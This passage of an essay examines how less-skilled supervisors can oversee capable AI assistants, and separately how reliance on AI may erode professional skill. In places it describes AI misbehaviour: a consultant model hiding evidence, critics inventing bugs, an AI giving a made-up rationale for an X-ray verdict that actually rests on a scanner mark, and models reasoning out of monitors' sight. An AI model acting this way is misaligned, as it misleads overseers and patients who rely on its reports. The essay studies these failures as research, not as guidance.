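A weak judge could settle a dispute about a calculation too large to check in full. Suppose one AI reports the total of about a million invoices, and a second AI claims that the total is wrong. The judge asks both for the subtotal of each half. Since they disagree about the total, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about, splits it in two, and asks again. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single invoice, which the judge can check.

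*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the mathematical result behind this idea. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can decide questions in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe includes problems far harder than the judge could settle alone or by checking a single written proof. The result requires that the debaters never miss a flaw and that disputes break down into steps the judge can check. Disputes about the invoices break down this way, unlike the question of whether a client should accept a settlement.

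Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had human experts argue about stories that the judge could not read, apart from short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. A year later, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while weaker AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in mathematics, coding and other subjects, using AI judges. Debate again led to better answers than consultancy, but it reliably improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked.

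That last finding limits what the others show. A true quotation helps a judge who cannot read the story because it supplies missing information, but it may not help a general lawyer who has the complete tax file and lacks the skill to assess it.

Recent experiments have tried to separate the effect of debate from what judges already know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' opinions before any argument began. Human judges became more accurate after a debate, but their accuracy did not really change after a consultancy (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Judges who were unsure at the start gained the most from debate, and those who ended up highly confident were more often right. A supervisor could therefore give some weight to their own confidence after hearing both sides.

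When weaker AI models acted as judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant gains to losses. This exception is important because a busy firm would be tempted to use a cheap model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable, but it tested a different use, training a stronger model with the weaker judge's verdicts as rewards.

Professionals already use consultancy without calling it that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In human consultancies, many of the wrong verdicts arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. A partner who asks an AI assistant to justify its own memo risks being misled in the same way.

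But consultancy looked so bad partly because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who trusted the consultant completely would have scored 50%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time is a much better consultant, which helps explain why the two studies in *Confirmation bias* could not improve on it. Debate is probably most valuable for the minority of questions where the assistant's answer is uncertain or the stakes are high. A firm could then have a second assistant, preferably from another developer, argue that the first is wrong and quote supporting documents.

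### AI critics, and how far any of this scales

An AI critic looks for faults in a piece of work without defending an alternative. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. Larger models also wrote better criticisms, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes, but their own work was harder to criticize. Whether supervision gets easier or harder as models grow therefore depends on whether their criticisms improve faster than their work becomes harder to criticize.

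Critics also make mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model it had trained to criticize code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. A supervisor who could not have found a bug may also be unable to tell a real bug from an invented one. The expert developers described earlier, who checked code with the help of AI reviews, at least had the skill to tell the difference.

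A supervisor can also break a hard question into easier ones that they can judge. Christiano and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train models and called it iterated amplification. A lawyer who cannot judge a tax opinion as a whole may be able to judge whether the client is resident in Brazil, whether the cited treaty is in force, and whether the arithmetic is right. Checking the parts separately can miss an error in how they fit together, such as a relevant tax that appears in none of them.

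Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly such methods weaken. They had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated their ability with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind is expected to score about one point in 11 games. At that gap, overseers succeeded about 52% of the time in debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time at finding a hidden culprit, spotting sabotaged code, and playing a war game. Success fell further as the overseen model grew stronger.

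These results come from games, and no one knows the Elo gap between a doctor and a diagnostic system. But they are a reason for caution about chains of supervision, in which a person oversees one model, which oversees a stronger one, and so on. If each link works 90% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of three works only about 73% of the time.

### Work that is hard to produce and easy to check

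Some work takes much less skill to check than to produce. A researcher or an AI model may take months to find a mathematical proof. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a small program can check every step in minutes or hours, and the result doesn't depend on the author's skill. Supervisors can then approve proofs they could never have found or even followed.

The supervisor still has to check that the proof is about the right statement. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of names and proves that the names always come out in alphabetical order. The same would be true of a program that deletes every name, because an empty list is in order. The supervisor also needs to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Writing a complete requirement can be difficult, but it usually takes less skill than the work itself.

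Some professional work is also easier to check than to do. Acute intermittent porphyria is a rare disease that causes severe abdominal pain, and doctors often don't think of it. If an AI assistant suggests it, the doctor can order a urine test during an attack, and a normal result makes the diagnosis very unlikely. The Microsoft study therefore overstates how much of a diagnostic AI's work doctors cannot judge. But many diagnoses have no quick test, and some patients need treatment before the result arrives.

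The table sorts a few kinds of work by how a supervisor with less skill than the assistant could check them.

| Work | What the supervisor can check | What stays beyond a less skilled supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That the checker accepted it and the statement is the right one | Very little |
| Legal citations | That each case exists and contains the quotation | Whether a better case exists |
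| Diagnosis with a confirming test | The test result | When to treat before the result |
| Diagnosis without one | The assistant's record on similar past patients | Whether this patient is an exception |
| Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit | That the facts and figures are right | Whether the advice is wise |
| A research paper | That the code runs and the numbers match | Whether the question was worth asking |

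AI has improved fastest on work that is easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with verifiable results, and AI has improved rapidly on those tasks. When the researchers instead asked leading AI agents for open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. A likely reason is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers, while an expert needs several hours to mark a research paper well.

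If they are right, supervisors' limited skill is currently a smaller problem than AI's best results suggest. When the assistant is far better than its supervisor, the supervisor can often check the result by other means. A competent professional can often recognize poor work even when the result is hard to check, as the reviewers who rejected those papers did without needing debate or a proctor.

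The reassurance has two limits. Very hard diagnosis falls between the extremes, because Microsoft could mark the answers only by knowing how each case had turned out, which a doctor at the bedside doesn't know. The position could also change quickly, since models improved so much in a year at designing evaluations for METR. If open-ended work keeps improving, it will pass the point where a typical supervisor can find its faults, with no urine test or proof checker to replace the supervisor's judgment.

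A firm can reduce the problem by asking for work in a form that is easier to check. If an assistant writes only "the lease forbids subletting", the partner has to search 80 pages to confirm it. If the firm also requires the clause number and the exact words, the partner can check the claim in a minute. Similarly, a spreadsheet with live formulas is easier to check than a column of figures. These requirements make it harder for the assistant to be wrong about what it cites, but it can still omit something relevant.

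### Supervising by asking questions

An attending physician who is unsure of a resident's diagnosis can ask how the resident reached it, what else it could be, and which findings ruled out the alternatives. The attending may learn that the resident never considered a blood clot, which is useful even if the attending couldn't have made the diagnosis. This works because the answers give some access to the thinking that produced the diagnosis.

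Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can review that text. Developers also use it for monitoring, typically by having another AI model read what the first is doing and planning, so that it can stop the first before it does harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this monitoring is becoming less dependable. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

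If a model has to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it, those steps are at least part of how it reached the answer, and a supervisor can find a false step and reject the conclusion. If the model can reach the same answer without writing anything, it may write its explanation separately to fit the answer. Suppose an AI system learns that X-rays from one hospital's emergency scanner usually show pneumonia, and it recognizes that scanner by a mark in the corner of the image. If asked for its reasons, it may describe a plausible shadow on the left lung. A doctor who is less skilled than the system at reading X-rays would have difficulty disputing that explanation.

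Attendings know that people also invent reasons after the fact. But an attending has usually reasoned in the same way as the resident, which helps in spotting an invented explanation. Supervisors have no experience of being an AI model, and the model may be better than any resident at making such an explanation convincing.

Supervisors can still ask questions whose answers they can test, such as what the assistant expects to happen next. For example, the assistant's diagnosis might imply that a patient's fever will fall within two days of starting a drug, and the doctor can check whether it does. The assistant should state its prediction before the outcome is known, because almost any outcome can be explained afterward.

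A supervisor can also test an assistant's explanation by changing the case and running it again. If the assistant writes that weight loss was decisive, the doctor can remove it from the case and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis stays the same, the explanation was wrong. If it changes, weight loss had some influence, but the diagnosis may still be wrong. The test takes no special diagnostic skill. It would not work with a resident, who would remember the first version.

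## Where future supervisors get their skill

Most ways of supervising an AI assistant require someone who can already judge its work. A firm needs such people to plant realistic errors, carry out blind second reviews and write the correct answers for its test contracts. Professions have trained such people by having juniors do the work while a senior corrects it.

Supervision of AI can protect clients while no longer training anyone. Suppose an associate overlooks a break clause in a lease. The partner circles it and explains what missing it would have cost the client, and the associate looks for break clauses from then on. When an AI assistant overlooks the clause, the partner can correct the draft just as well, but no junior learns from the correction. In an earlier example, a partner corrected 30 of 1,000 AI-drafted documents. If associates had written those documents, they could have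 learned from all 30 corrections.

Reliance on AI could weaken a profession's skill in three ways. Experienced people may lose a skill they no longer use, juniors may never acquire it, or juniors may learn it wrongly by copying the AI's mistakes. An expert who is out of practice may recover quickly, but a junior who never had the skill needs teaching, and one who learned it wrongly may not know it.

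### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from before and after doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience.

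In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas, much as hurried cytotechnologists miss abnormal cells, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The doctors also knew when the AI was off. The detection rate fell most at the centers where it had been highest. This could partly be regression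 to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another, that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because exposure to it had already made the unaided doctors worse.

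Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a general trend over time on the grounds that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same reasoning counts against deskilling. The mechanism they propose, that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, is about attention, which might recover within weeks. The study gives hospitals good reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that experts lose their skills.

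### Never acquiring it

Evidence about learning is stronger because researchers have run randomized trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group using AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, or about 15% of the available marks (the paper reports 17%), and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to encountering more errors and fixing them alone.

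They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
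| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and more than half the participants had at least seven years' experience. The trial shows how professionals pick up a new tool in an hour, and only suggests what happens to a junior over three years. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. But Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant, and they expect the loss to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user.

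Other experiments suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles unaided before and after a stage where they could request help. Those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. How often they asked for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability.

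AI can also do some of the senior's part in training. In another trial in the same review, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a paper on a system built for learning through practice, reports larger immediate gains with that system than with a plain AI assistant. The system's advantage over an AI set up as a teacher was too uncertain to count as a finding.

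Junior developers describe similar trade-offs at work. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, and asked only about matters such as project conventions, business rules and architecture. This saves the seniors time, but they also lose a way of finding out what a junior doesn't know.

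### Learning the AI's mistakes

There is less evidence that people learn wrong habits from AI. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers classified images in a medical-themed task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those volunteers kept making the same errors when they later worked without it. The task was artificial, and a trained doctor would have other knowledge to check the AI's suggestions against, but a first-year associate who learns a field mainly from an assistant's drafts may not.

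Juniors can pick up bad habits from an AI, as they always have from seniors. But a resident works under several attendings, one of whom may correct what another taught, whereas an AI's mistake can reach every junior who uses it. Those juniors would later struggle to catch that mistake in the AI's work, because it would look right to them.

### Fewer juniors to promote

A profession could also run short of supervisors because firms hire fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyzed US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10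 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these figures do not show that AI caused the gap. Trends in exposed and less exposed jobs already differed during the pandemic. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it halves after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. National survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of only about two points, compared with 13 in the payroll records for the same period.

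Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has changed no differently at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses have been hiring less whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI, although Signal49's own research found that employers who adopt AI are more likely to cut junior roles. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, find that Canada's youth labor market is weakest among teenagers, few of whom would be starting professional careers.

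It is too early to conclude that AI is shrinking the supply of future supervisors, but a firm that waits for certainty may be too late to prevent a shortage. Suppose a firm hires 20 associates a year, and a quarter of them become supervising partners after ten years. If it cuts hiring to 16 in 2027, it will still gain five partners a year until 2037, then only four. If it restores hiring when it notices the shortage, the number will not recover until 2047. The associates it did hire may also have had less practice. The firm could recruit partners from competitors, but that would not relieve a shortage across the profession.

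AI has improved so quickly that it may come to need much less supervision, and fewer supervisors may then be enough. But training too few juniors would be harder to correct than training too many. Extra juniors would mean some wasted salaries, but a firm short of reviewers with ten years' experience could not train them quickly.

### Protecting practice without AI

The most direct response is to have juniors do some work without AI. An associate could draft a contract alone, compare it with the assistant's version, then discuss the differences with a partner, and the client would still get the better draft.

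This takes time. If ten associates each spend four hours a week on such work for 46 weeks, the firm gives up 1,840 hours, roughly one associate's working year, plus the partner's time. Clients will probably refuse to pay for it. Shen and Tamkin found no significant time penalty for working without AI, but today's agents are much more capable than the assistant they tested, so the penalty is probably larger now.

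A rule against using AI may also fail if nobody checks. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the next pilot after a stricter warning. An associate with a deadline is more tempted. The firm could allow questions about concepts and forbid only requests for a finished draft, which fits the experiments better than a complete ban.

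### Testing supervisors without AI

Experienced supervisors could take periodic tests of their unaided skill. The Polish centers switched off their AI on certain days, which could serve this purpose. But one doctor's ordinary work gives too little information. A hospital would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies from one doctor in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors averaged about 42 each before the AI was introduced and 34 after. Days without AI could also harm patients if the AI finds adenomas that the doctor would miss.

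Recorded cases avoid both problems. A doctor could watch 100 recordings once a year, 50 of them with adenomas that experts have confirmed. If the doctor found 45 one year and 35 the next on an equally difficult set, chance would be unlikely to explain the drop. The doctor might concentrate harder during a test than on a normal afternoon, so recordings are better at detecting lost knowledge than lost attention. Detecting a decline also doesn't reverse it. Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now."

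### Whether reviewing can be taught directly

Another response is to train juniors as reviewers of AI work from the start. Its supporters can argue that reviewing is a separate skill and that years of drafting are a slow way to learn it. Someone who will spend a career checking contracts may not need to write hundreds of them first. The training of cytotechnologists, who learn specifically to find abnormal cells, gives this view some support.

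Giving juniors the review queue would be a poor way to teach them to review. If an assistant makes serious errors in 1% of its drafts, a junior who reads 500 drafts a year will see about five. The accounting students in Carrasco's experiment found only about one in eight planted errors, so a beginner might notice one of the five and never learn about the rest. A firm could instead plant errors in 50 drafts and show the junior afterward where they were. It would still need an experienced person to review the real work, so this training saves little labor at first.

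The audit experiments suggest that reviewing depends on knowledge of the field, since even experienced reviewers did badly outside their own industries. A general course in checking AI output would not be enough. But the experiments do not show that auditors must prepare accounts to gain this knowledge, and perhaps they could learn it from well-chosen cases.

Shen and Tamkin's results suggest the opposite, because developers who did the work themselves became better at diagnosing errors than those who had help. But they seem to have learned by encountering errors and resolving them, and a course could supply many more errors per hour than ordinary work does. The trial also had no group that trained in reviewing. The communication trial shows that practice with AI feedback can quickly teach people how to talk to others, but it didn't test whether such practice teaches them to find faults in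 someone else's work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a possible limit to direct teaching. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentorship and repeated exposure to real situations. A course can probably teach reviewers to spot a wrong date or a missing standard clause, but noticing that a contract omits something a particular client needs may depend more on having advised clients and seen what went wrong.

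A large firm could test whether reviewers need drafting experience by randomly assigning new associates to spend a year either writing drafts and having them corrected or reviewing drafts with known errors, with equal hours of teaching. Both groups would then review unfamiliar AI work containing mechanical errors, conceptual errors and omissions. If those trained only to review caught as many of each kind as those who had drafted, the firm could drop any drafting practice meant only to prepare people to review. Until someone runs such a trial, firms should have juniors do both, because if juniors trained only to review could not recognize the most serious mistakes, a firm would take years to find out.
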